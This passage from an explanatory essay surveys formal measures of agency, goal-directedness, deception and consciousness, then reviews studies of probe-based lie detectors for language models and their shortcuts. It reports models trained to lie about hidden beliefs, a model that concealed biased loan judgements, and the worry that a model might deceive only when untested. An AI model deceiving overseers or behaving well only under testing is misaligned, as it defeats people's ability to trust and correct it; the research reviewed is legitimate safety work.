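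Chis-Ciure and Levin might accept a positive score for a protein, because they think of cognition as a continuum that may start below single cells, with networks of molecules or even materials. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes the dispute over such views. Critics warn that a permissive definition makes cognition trivial, because it covers anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings. Researchers on the other side treat this as a question for experiments, and they apply tools from behavioural science to unfamiliar systems to see where the tools help.

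That is a sensible way to decide whether to study a protein as a problem-solver. But K's ranking is a problem, because saying that a protein has more intelligence than a flatworm is a stronger claim than saying that it has a trace of intelligence. High scores for systems nobody calls agents are a warning sign for a measure of agency or intelligence, especially if those systems score above others whose agency is much less in doubt.

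### What K can still compare

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline. They say the random searcher must have the same possible moves, costs and constraints as the real one, and that K has a value only relative to a fully specified problem. They consider this a strength, because researchers have to state choices they might otherwise leave vague.

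Chis-Ciure and Levin stated all their assumptions, so anyone can work out how the result changes with five genes or twenty. But being open about two baselines doesn't make them comparable. If K holds only relative to a stated problem, then 2.2 for crossing a dish and 21 for choosing genes measure different things.

K works better for comparing two systems on the same problem. If one strain of amoeba crosses the dish in 100 seconds and another takes 200, their K values differ by 0.3 whatever the baseline is, because it cancels out. The difference reflects only that one strain is twice as fast. So K is most trustworthy where researchers could have compared the two times directly.

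### Finding the agent first

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that building the baseline requires already knowing where the agent is. He discusses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any turn but can predict that they will arrive. He might measure the friend's optimisation power by comparing the journey with one in which the friend turns at random at every junction.

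But if Yudkowsky simply didn't know the route, he would still expect to reach the airport whichever way the car turned first, because he believes the friend is trying to get there. To imagine the random journey, he has to forget the friend's goal while remembering the roads, the car and how to drive. That means separating the agent from everything else before measuring anything. Demski concludes that this type of measure can be used to check something we already think is an agent, but not to find agents.

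The amoeba calculation requires the same kind of separation. The random cell can still crawl but can't follow the gradient, so K measures only the benefit of sensing direction. If the baseline is instead a dead cell of the same size drifting in water, the standard formula for drifting particles gives roughly 230,000 seconds to cover the distance, which raises K to 3.4. Both baselines are valid, but with the dead cell, K also includes the benefit of being able to crawl.

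A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the default distribution "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good measure should reflect that. But anyone estimating how unlikely a taco is in each place must already know what makes it easy or hard to get. A second warning sign is therefore that the observer supplies the baseline and nothing about the system shows which baseline is right. Universal intelligence has the same problem with its choice of reference machine.

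### The bottle cap

A system could be said to optimise something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan gave a bottle cap as a counterexample, which he credits largely to Demski. A bottle keeps its water much longer with its cap on than with no cap or a cap with a hole in it, so by this definition the cap is optimising the amount of water in the bottle, even though it is only a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in.

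Yudkowsky's extra condition deals with this case, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". So Filan added a second example, his liver. It is complicated, and if it were missing or behaved at random, he would die and earn no money. But it would be odd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

One reply is that a real optimiser succeeds in a much wider range of circumstances. A bottle cap with arms that screwed itself back on would be more like an agent than an ordinary cap, which keeps the water in only until someone unscrews it. This seems right, but someone then has to choose the circumstances and decide how to weight them.

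Filan thinks a good definition should refer to how a system works inside. For example, a programmer can tell from some algorithms' code that each step improves on the last, without running them or comparing them with chance. He didn't have a general definition of this kind.

### Six reasonable requirements

The problem may be with the formulas. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so in 2023 Matt MacDermott and a co-author looked for a better formula that would use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

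One of their examples has three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives an equal chance of the best and worst outcomes, for an expected utility of 2. The first action scores 0.58 bits on Yudkowsky's measure and the second scores 0.79, so the action with the lower expected utility counts as more optimisation.

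They asked for a measure with six properties:

1. Its value changes smoothly when the probabilities or utilities change.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
4. The score is zero if expected utility stays the same.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. The score for a mixture of two results is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

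The second and third properties are included because utility has no natural unit or zero. MacDermott and his co-author proved that any measure with all six properties is expected utility, with zero set at the default and the unit set by some rule. One such rule divides by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If these are the best and worst outcomes, the two actions above score 0.17 and −0.08.

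They thought a clever choice of unit might still give something interesting, but considered the result moderately strong evidence against this. The result also counts against comparisons between systems. With this unit, going from the worst outcome to the best is worth 1 for both an amoeba and a person, but only because the unit is defined that way.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested solving this problem by giving up the sixth property. His measure starts with how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is then the smallest disturbance that would have led to a result at least as good, so wasted effort doesn't count. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. Raising the chance of the good one to 70% counts as 0.13 bits, and raising it to 90% counts as 0.74. Because 70% is halfway between 50% and 90%,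 the sixth property would require the first figure to be half the second, or 0.37 bits.

Garrabrant's measure has the other five properties and does not revert to expected utility. But like the other measures, it takes the default probabilities as given, so it does not answer Demski's objection.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, instead of how much the system achieves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in describing something as having goals if this helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

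To calculate it, a researcher proposes a goal and builds a set of models of a system pursuing it, from hopeless to perfect. Each model is as random as it can be for its level of success. The researcher picks the model that best predicts the system's behaviour and compares it with a model that assumes purely random choices:

MEG = average of ln (probability the best model gave to the action taken) − ln (1 ÷ number of possible actions)

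For a system that makes several decisions, the calculation adds up this quantity over all of them.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts this with 80% probability, so the first term averages −0.50. Random choice gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well.

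MEG handles some of the earlier cases well. If a bottle cap has only one possible action, it scores zero because assuming a goal can't improve the prediction of what it does. MEG is also always zero for a goal that the system can't affect.

However, a thermostat that always turns the heater on or off correctly would score 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. A mouse that faced ten choices like the one above, and got each right 80% of the time, would score 1.9, nearly three times as much as a mouse that faced one choice and always chose correctly. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

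MEG also depends on how difficult the goal is. In tests on simulated agents in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, MEG correctly fell towards zero as the agents' moves became more random. But with a larger target area, it also fell for agents that pursued the target perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. A system might also score low because nobody included the variable it was really pursuing. They suggest treating MEG as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.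 On this reading, a higher MEG need not indicate a more goal-directed system.

### Whether the observer decides

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and its behaviour might fit all three equally well. They also point out that MEG's models treat each agent as if it were alone. If two mice are after the same cheese and one walks away, it might have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To tell which, the other mouse has to reason about what the first is thinking, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

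*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is less pessimistic, noting that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. But this requires the agent to pursue its goal perfectly, even in new environments, and the experimenter to observe everything and design those environments. Since language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, the researchers look inside them for representations of the goal, which is closer to what Filan wanted. Rajcic and Søgaard think this still leaves open how specific the goal is.

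Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the more general claim that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that judging each one requires an arbitrary choice:

- The system has a boundary. A person using a stick might include the stick or not.
- It is the source of its own actions. The answer can depend on which variables are in the causal model.
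- It has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the description "wants 20°C", so someone has to decide which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts to its circumstances. A rule that gives a different action for each situation is adaptive if any change of action counts, but fixed if only a change of rule counts.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, for later work.

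A measurement can depend on a frame and still be useful. A passenger's speed is different when measured from the train and from the platform, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. No similar conversion exists yet for agency. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they don't offer a way to convert results between frames.

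Chis-Ciure and Levin seem to accept a role for the observer. They say that attributing cognition to a system is a claim about which methods work for interacting with it, and that different observers can usefully interpret the same events in different ways. This view is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with putting an amoeba, a worm and a cortex on one axis.

### A lamp that passes a test for agency

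Two recent proposals use a system's flow of information instead of its goals. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define a quantity called bi-predictability:

P = I(state and action; next state) ÷ [H(state) + H(action) + H(next state)]

H is the uncertainty about each variable in bits, and I is mutual information, as in the early formula for phi. P can't exceed 0.5 in any system without quantum effects. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, had a P of about 0.48. Trained AI agents controlling a simulated running robot had a P of 0.33. Hafez and colleagues interpret the agents' lower P as a consequence of being able to act.

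They say a system has agency if it meets three conditions. Its current state must not fully determine its action, its action must affect what happens next, and predicting forwards must leave a different amount of uncertainty from inferring backwards.

A lamp and a coin meet all three. Suppose someone tosses a coin every minute and flips the lamp's switch if it lands heads. The lamp's state doesn't determine the toss, and the toss affects whether the lamp is on next. The lamp's present state and the toss together determine its next state. But given only the next state, two combinations of earlier state and toss are possible, so the uncertainty differs between the two directions. Each of the three variables has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is also 1 bit, so P is 1/3. By this test the lamp and coin system has agency, with the same P as the trained robot controllers.

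A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would fail the first condition, however well it played. Hafez and colleagues count the randomness in how a language model picks its words as choice, so by their definition a model that always picked the most likely word would have no agency until a little randomness was added.

P may still be useful for detecting faults. When the researchers disturbed the simulated robot, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors, a monitor based on P and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for one based on the robot's reward, and detected them sooner. This is good evidence that P can help detect faults, but it doesn't show that P measures agency.

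### Memory and adaptation

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, make a more modest proposal. They divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems respond only to their current input.
- Class II systems also have a memory of past inputs, but they always follow the same rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

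They argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III isn't enough. They illustrate the classes with simulations of a simple thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The ordinary memristor is in Class II, while a version that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity is in Class III.

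Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, so an electrical component can pass it without contradicting the theory. The classes could help rule systems out, but they don't show which of two Class III systems has more agency.

Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' conclusion because it would make agency a feature of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But their own classes also seem to depend on perspective. The adaptive memristor adjusts two internal quantities according to fixed equations. It belongs in Class III if those quantities count as part of its rule, because the rule then changes, but in Class II if they count as part of its memory, because the rule then stays fixed.

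Even the thermostat is hard to classify. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers use both names for a thermostat that simply switches the heating on or off. Many of these switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. In between, the heater stays as it was, so its state depends on what happened earlier. Whether the thermostat counts as having a memory therefore depends on whether the description includes the gap between the two temperatures.

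## Measures of deception, from animal signals to language models

Insects, like people, can sometimes reach their goals by misleading others, so a measure of deception meant for any kind of system can't rely on beliefs or intentions. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that uses only probabilities and the payoffs to the sender and the receiver.

### Bits of misinformation

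Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, set out Skyrms's definition. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It deceives if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, gives Skyrms's formula for the information a signal carries about a state:

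information = log₂ (probability after the signal ÷ probability before it)

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose half the females near a male are predators, and that every potential mate gives the mating flash but only a quarter of the predators do. Among 80 females, 40 mates and 10 predators flash, so one flash in five comes from a predator. A flash therefore lowers the probability that the female is a predator from 0.5 to 0.2. When she is a predator, the flash carries log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −1.32 bits about the true state. The predator gains a meal and the male dies, so the flash also meets the condition about benefit.

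The score depends on how many predators use the trick:

| Share of predators that flash | Probability of "predator" after a flash | Bits about the true state |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −5.66 |
| 25% | 0.2 | −1.32 |
| 50% | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

If hardly any predators flash, each one that does is very misleading. If they all flash, the score is zero, even though that is when responding to a flash is riskiest for a male.

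### Is an expected lie still a lie?

In the last row, the males have in effect adjusted to the trick. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the predator's flash is still deceptive or now just means "mate or predator".

Whether a signal counts as misinformation under Skyrms's definition depends on which states are included. Suppose the possible states are "mate", "predator" and "no female nearby", and all three start out equally likely. A flash rules out the third, so the probabilities of "mate" and "predator" each rise from 1/3 to 1/2. If a predator sent the flash, it raised the probability of "mate", which is false, so the flash counts as misinformation again.

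Fallis and Lewis object to this part of the definition. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over an empty one. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although one of those cups is also empty. By Skyrms's definition you now have misinformation, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. It follows that the predator's flash is no longer deceptive once all predators use it. They accept this consequence and call the flash "sneaky" instead.

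Other accounts still count the firefly as deceptive. In 2014 the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggested that a signal's content is what it would convey at the nearest equilibrium where different kinds of sender use different signals. On this account the flash means "mate", and a predator's flash is false however common it becomes. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later offered their own account of content, on which mimicry misleads the receiver. An account like Birch's fits the ordinary use of "deception" better, but then whether a signal is false no longer depends on the number of bits.

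The score also depends on which states are listed. With a quarter of the predators flashing, adding "no female nearby" to the list moves the score from −1.32 to −0.74 bits, although no firefly has changed its behaviour. Phi and K have the same graining problem.

The condition that the sender benefits has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the sender's payoff is compared with. Skyrms compares it with what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal, 0 from revealing the full truth and 12 from a signal that reveals nothing. Skyrms's definition counts the misleading signal as deception. But the sender would do better without misleading anyone, so the signal may just be a mistake that evolution or learning would remove.

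Martínez argues that even fair, cooperative signalling can count as deceptive. In one of Skyrms's games, where the sender and receiver want partly different things, Martínez finds an arrangement exactly halfway between the best outcome for each. One of its signals sometimes lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 30%, to the sender's benefit. This makes the signal deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's stricter test. Martínez doesn't reject the definition but thinks it is awkward to say that the sender is manipulating the receiver here. This seems a better objection to the word "manipulation" than to "deception", since players bluff often in a fair poker game.

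### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception in AI systems. To separate it from other kinds, they adapt a classification of animal deception that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson published in 1986:

- Passive deception: a stick insect looks like a twig. This is a fact about its body, and it can't stop.
- Conditioned deception: an opossum plays dead when something threatens it. It responds to its situation, but by instinct. Learned habits also belong here, such as a dog whining at the door because whining has got it into the garden before.
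- Tactical deception: a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think.

An experimenter can tell a habit from a tactic by changing what the target believes. If a dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably following a habit. A poker player who found out that an opponent had seen their cards would stop bluffing.

Suppose the insect, the opossum and the bluff each lower an observer's probability for the truth from 0.5 to 0.2. All three then score −1.32 bits. That score may be a reasonable measure of how badly each one misleads its audience, but it doesn't predict what the deceiver would do in a new situation, which is what people most want to know about an AI system. A language model that made an honest mistake could also score −1.32. Only the condition about benefit could separate the mistake from a lie, and it isn't clear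 what benefits a language model. If reward during training counts as a benefit, a habit of flattering users could qualify as deception even without a plan to deceive.

Smith and colleagues focus on tactical deception because a model capable of it might behave well only during testing. The lower levels of deception can still do harm, for example when a chatbot's flattery reinforces a vulnerable person's delusions. But developers can measure flattery in a model's ordinary behaviour and adjust its training without a deception detector.

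"Deception" can refer to an effect on the audience, a habit or a plan, and a single number is unlikely to be right for all three. A word that covers several properties is a warning sign, because people can easily mistake a measure of one for a measure of another. The ambiguity also affects test data. If the data labelled reflexes as deception, a perfect detector of tactical deception would score poorly for correctly ignoring them.

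### How a probe produces a score

Many detectors for language models use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

This example uses three activations, but real models have thousands at each layer. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, and b is −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. The standard formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) converts this to a probability of 0.82. Researchers usually average over the tokens in a response and flag the response if the result is above a threshold.

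The weights come from labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) follow a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same response in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the…". They leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't use whether the finished statement is true. They then fit the weights to best predict which instruction the model was given.

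The 0.82 is therefore the probability that the model had the "deceptive" instruction. Treating it as the probability that a model is deceiving someone requires a further assumption, which researchers have to test on other data.

Researchers often report results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

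### When the setting changes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Its average AUROC was 0.69. It reached 0.98 on a collection of straightforward lies the model was prompted to tell, but only 0.37 on one where pressure led the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly. When they trained a probe on part of each collection and tested it on the rest of that collection, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. So a probe trained on almost any one of these collections can work well on that collection, but much of what it learns doesn't carry over to the others.

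They also trained 2,000 probes to see what affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. The best single probe averaged 0.72. Using the best specialised probe for each collection raised the average to 0.80, but that figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. They sensibly advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a probe suited to each, which means giving up on a single measure of deception.

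A probe that detects lies on new topics may not be measuring deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on 12 geography facts worked perfectly on science and history, and the same was true for every other pairing of the three subjects. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the fiction game.

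Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in eight existing probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, true answers followed the assistant prompt and false ones followed the role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt alone. In the second, true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

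A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then had to compare "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
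|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own examples | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth probe was trained on about 130,000 responses, the largest training set of the eight, but it still almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer higher. Seven of the eight existing probes scored below 0.5 on this test. The other scored 0.96 but ranked every pair the wrong way round on a different test.

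Von Klinski and colleagues' probe did well partly because its training examples included instructions to give false answers, so following instructions no longer meant telling the truth. It also scored at least 0.90 on both role-play tests in all three models. This is progress, but Von Klinski and colleagues expect other shortcuts to remain. On one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known shortcuts, but only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

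The results so far come from models prompted to lie or play a part. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also trained models to lie. They first tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models, and all four worked better on more capable models. They then built 13 models with a hidden belief or habit that each would deny when asked. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

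| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe based on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The first three lost most of their accuracy, even though the researchers retrained them for each model. The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But its threshold no longer separated them, because the same score had come to mean something different.

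Thresholds can also be miscalculated within one setting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test, with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of harmless responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the method as described, the probe caught 73%.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one of several tools for checking models. This conclusion seems fair for the kind of models the study tested. No one has yet found a highly capable model that learned to deceive people for its own ends, so it is uncertain how well the detectors would work on one.

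### Three doubts about the labels

Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which the labels used to test a detector can be wrong.

A response that looks deceptive may be a reflex rather than a strategy. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded bias against some nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for those applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but the summaries alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

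A model that gives a false answer in a test may be playing a part. In one test from the MASK collection, the model is cast as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and must answer the President's questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK would label as dishonest. But it also wrote stage directions in which the agent snaps to attention and keeps a steady gaze, which looks more like writing fiction than trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

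A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, which normally gives its real name, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then identified itself as Qwen. They conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was sincere even though it looked like a lie. Telling it to stop role-playing rarely made it identify as Gemini again, whereas the same request nearly always worked after a MASK prompt, and also worked when the original prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Gemini might instead have been following its instructions very closely, but that wouldn't easily explain why the word "pretend" made such a difference.

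The labelled examples also contain ordinary mistakes. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check one widely used collection, which counts a wrong answer to a dangerous question as a lie if the model that gave it answers correctly elsewhere. The checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

Doubt about the labels used to validate a metric is a warning sign. A high score might mean only that the detector and the labels depend on the same shortcut. For instance, if researchers label every response to a "be dishonest" prompt as a lie, a detector that only recognizes that prompt will look like an excellent lie detector.

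### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They would not have to identify a goal, but they would still need to know what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues treat the normal assistant's consistent answers as its beliefs, so a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying. They argue that users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. This approach gives the clearest labels of the five, but it measures something other than strategic deception, because it counts role-play as lying and misses deception that uses true statements.

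The model's written reasoning can also provide labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and this method would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intent. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the hidden belief showed in the model's reasoning, and they say this partly explains why their AI judge did so well.

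Training a known belief into a model is a third option, but researchers then have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to lie about. The evidence for their own models is more convincing. They trained one to assume that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". In new tasks where gender mattered, the better version of these models made the trained assumption 78% of the time. A model's behavior is stronger evidence of its beliefs than its descriptions of itself, though this method is limited to beliefs that affect other tasks.

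Researchers could avoid artificial scenarios by studying deception that arises without their arranging it. When an AI agent writes code or uses other software, they can also check whether its actions contradict its statements. But its behavior usually has more possible explanations than in an arranged scenario, including habits from training, and current models may rarely deceive strategically in these settings.

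The last workaround is to hope that a detector built on simple cases will also work on strategic deception. It might, and Smith and colleagues don't rule it out. But nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception, and the drop in detectors' performance from prompted to trained lies is not encouraging.

They also suggest a test that doesn't need a label for each statement. Two equally good players could compete in a game that sometimes rewards lying, and only one of them would have the detector. If that player won clearly more than half the games, the detector would be giving useful information. It would have to work in several different games, because in some games a player's role is enough to predict whether they will lie.

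### When writers report their own beliefs

With people, researchers can at least ask what they believe. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked volunteers to argue in writing for particular statements and to report whether they believed them. This produced three collections of arguments, one in English and two in German. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Because arguing for something can change a person's mind, two of the collections recorded beliefs before and after the writing.

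Several kinds of classifier, including large language models, did well on some established collections of deceptive text but little better than chance on all three new ones. In the new collections, signs of lying used in earlier research, such as fewer first-person pronouns or less detail, had almost no correlation with the labels. Some of these signs were weakly correlated with the labels in the older collections, but which ones varied from one collection to another. The language models, including the larger ones, tended to classify most texts as truthful. They often treated factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, which is misleading when someone argues insincerely for a true statement.

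Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the earlier successes came mostly from accidental features of how researchers had collected the texts. The failure on three collections in two languages supports this, but the new labels are also open to doubt. The volunteers had little to gain from lying well, and signs of deception may be stronger when more is at stake. They were also writing at a researcher's request, and someone who argues for a claim they reject as part of an exercise may not be trying to fool the reader, just as Gemini wasn't when it played the secret service agent.

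## Whether one number is enough and means the same in each population

In the tests of lie detectors, choosing a specialised probe for each kind of deception worked better than using one probe for all of them. More generally, when a property has several aspects, a single score can summarise it well only if those aspects tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose system A scores 9 on one aspect of intelligence and 2 on another, while system B scores 2 and 9. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If the first aspect counts for 60% of the total, A leads by 6.2 to 4.8, and if it counts for 40%, B leads by the same margin. The scores don't determine which weights are right, so nobody can rank A and B without first deciding how much each aspect matters. Some comparisons don't require that decision, since a system that scored 1 on both aspects would come last whatever the weights.

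### Profiles of consciousness

Doctors often place patients on a scale of consciousness that runs from deep coma to full alertness. In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that these states differ in several ways, so they don't form a series of levels. According to the review *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024), they suggested two families of dimensions. One covers what a person can experience in a given state, and the other covers how far the person can act on those experiences or report them. Bayne and Carter later gave the example of psychedelic drugs, which seem to enrich perception and imagination but impair attention and self-control. It is therefore unclear whether someone who has taken them is more or less conscious than usual.

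Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, extend this approach to animals. They propose five dimensions:

- Perceptual richness: how much detail the animal perceives. Each sense needs its own assessment, since elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than people but less detailed vision.
- Evaluative richness: how finely it registers things as good or bad. Rats will put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh one against the other.
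- Unity: whether all its experiences belong to a single perspective.
- Temporality: how far its experience joins up over time, including memories and plans.
- Selfhood: how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

Birds may combine a low value on one dimension with a high value on another. They have nothing like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the human brain. For a large part of the visual field, nearly all pigeons that learn a task with one eye can't do it with the other. But California scrub-jays plan ahead when they store food. If scrub-jays' brains turned out to be as divided as pigeons' brains, they would have low unity and high temporality.

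Birch and colleagues conclude that asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". This seems too strong as a general rule. Some pairs of states can still be ranked, as other philosophers have replied to Bayne, because one state may exceed the other on every dimension. An alert person presumably exceeds a heavily sedated one on all of them.

How often this happens depends on the number of dimensions and how closely they are related. If the dimensions were unrelated, one system in a random pair would lead on both of two dimensions half the time, but on all five of Birch and colleagues' dimensions in only 1 pair in 16. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a rival framework by Dung and Newen with ten dimensions, where one system would lead on all ten in only 1 pair in 512.

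Researchers have no agreed way to count the dimensions. Birch and colleagues say that visual richness has at least three components: how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can detect and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. If these are poorly correlated across species, Birch and colleagues would consider comparing them separately.

### A profile of agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose six measures for biological agency and say that their purpose is "not to assign a single agency score". One of the six, the semantic closure index, concerns the parts that connect a signal to a response, such as a cell's receptors:

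index = importance of the parts the system maintains itself ÷ importance of all such parts

Researchers would estimate a part's importance by disturbing it and seeing how badly the system copes. If three parts have importances of 5, 3 and 2 and the system maintains the first two, the index is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A thermostat would score 0 because a factory makes its sensor and switch.

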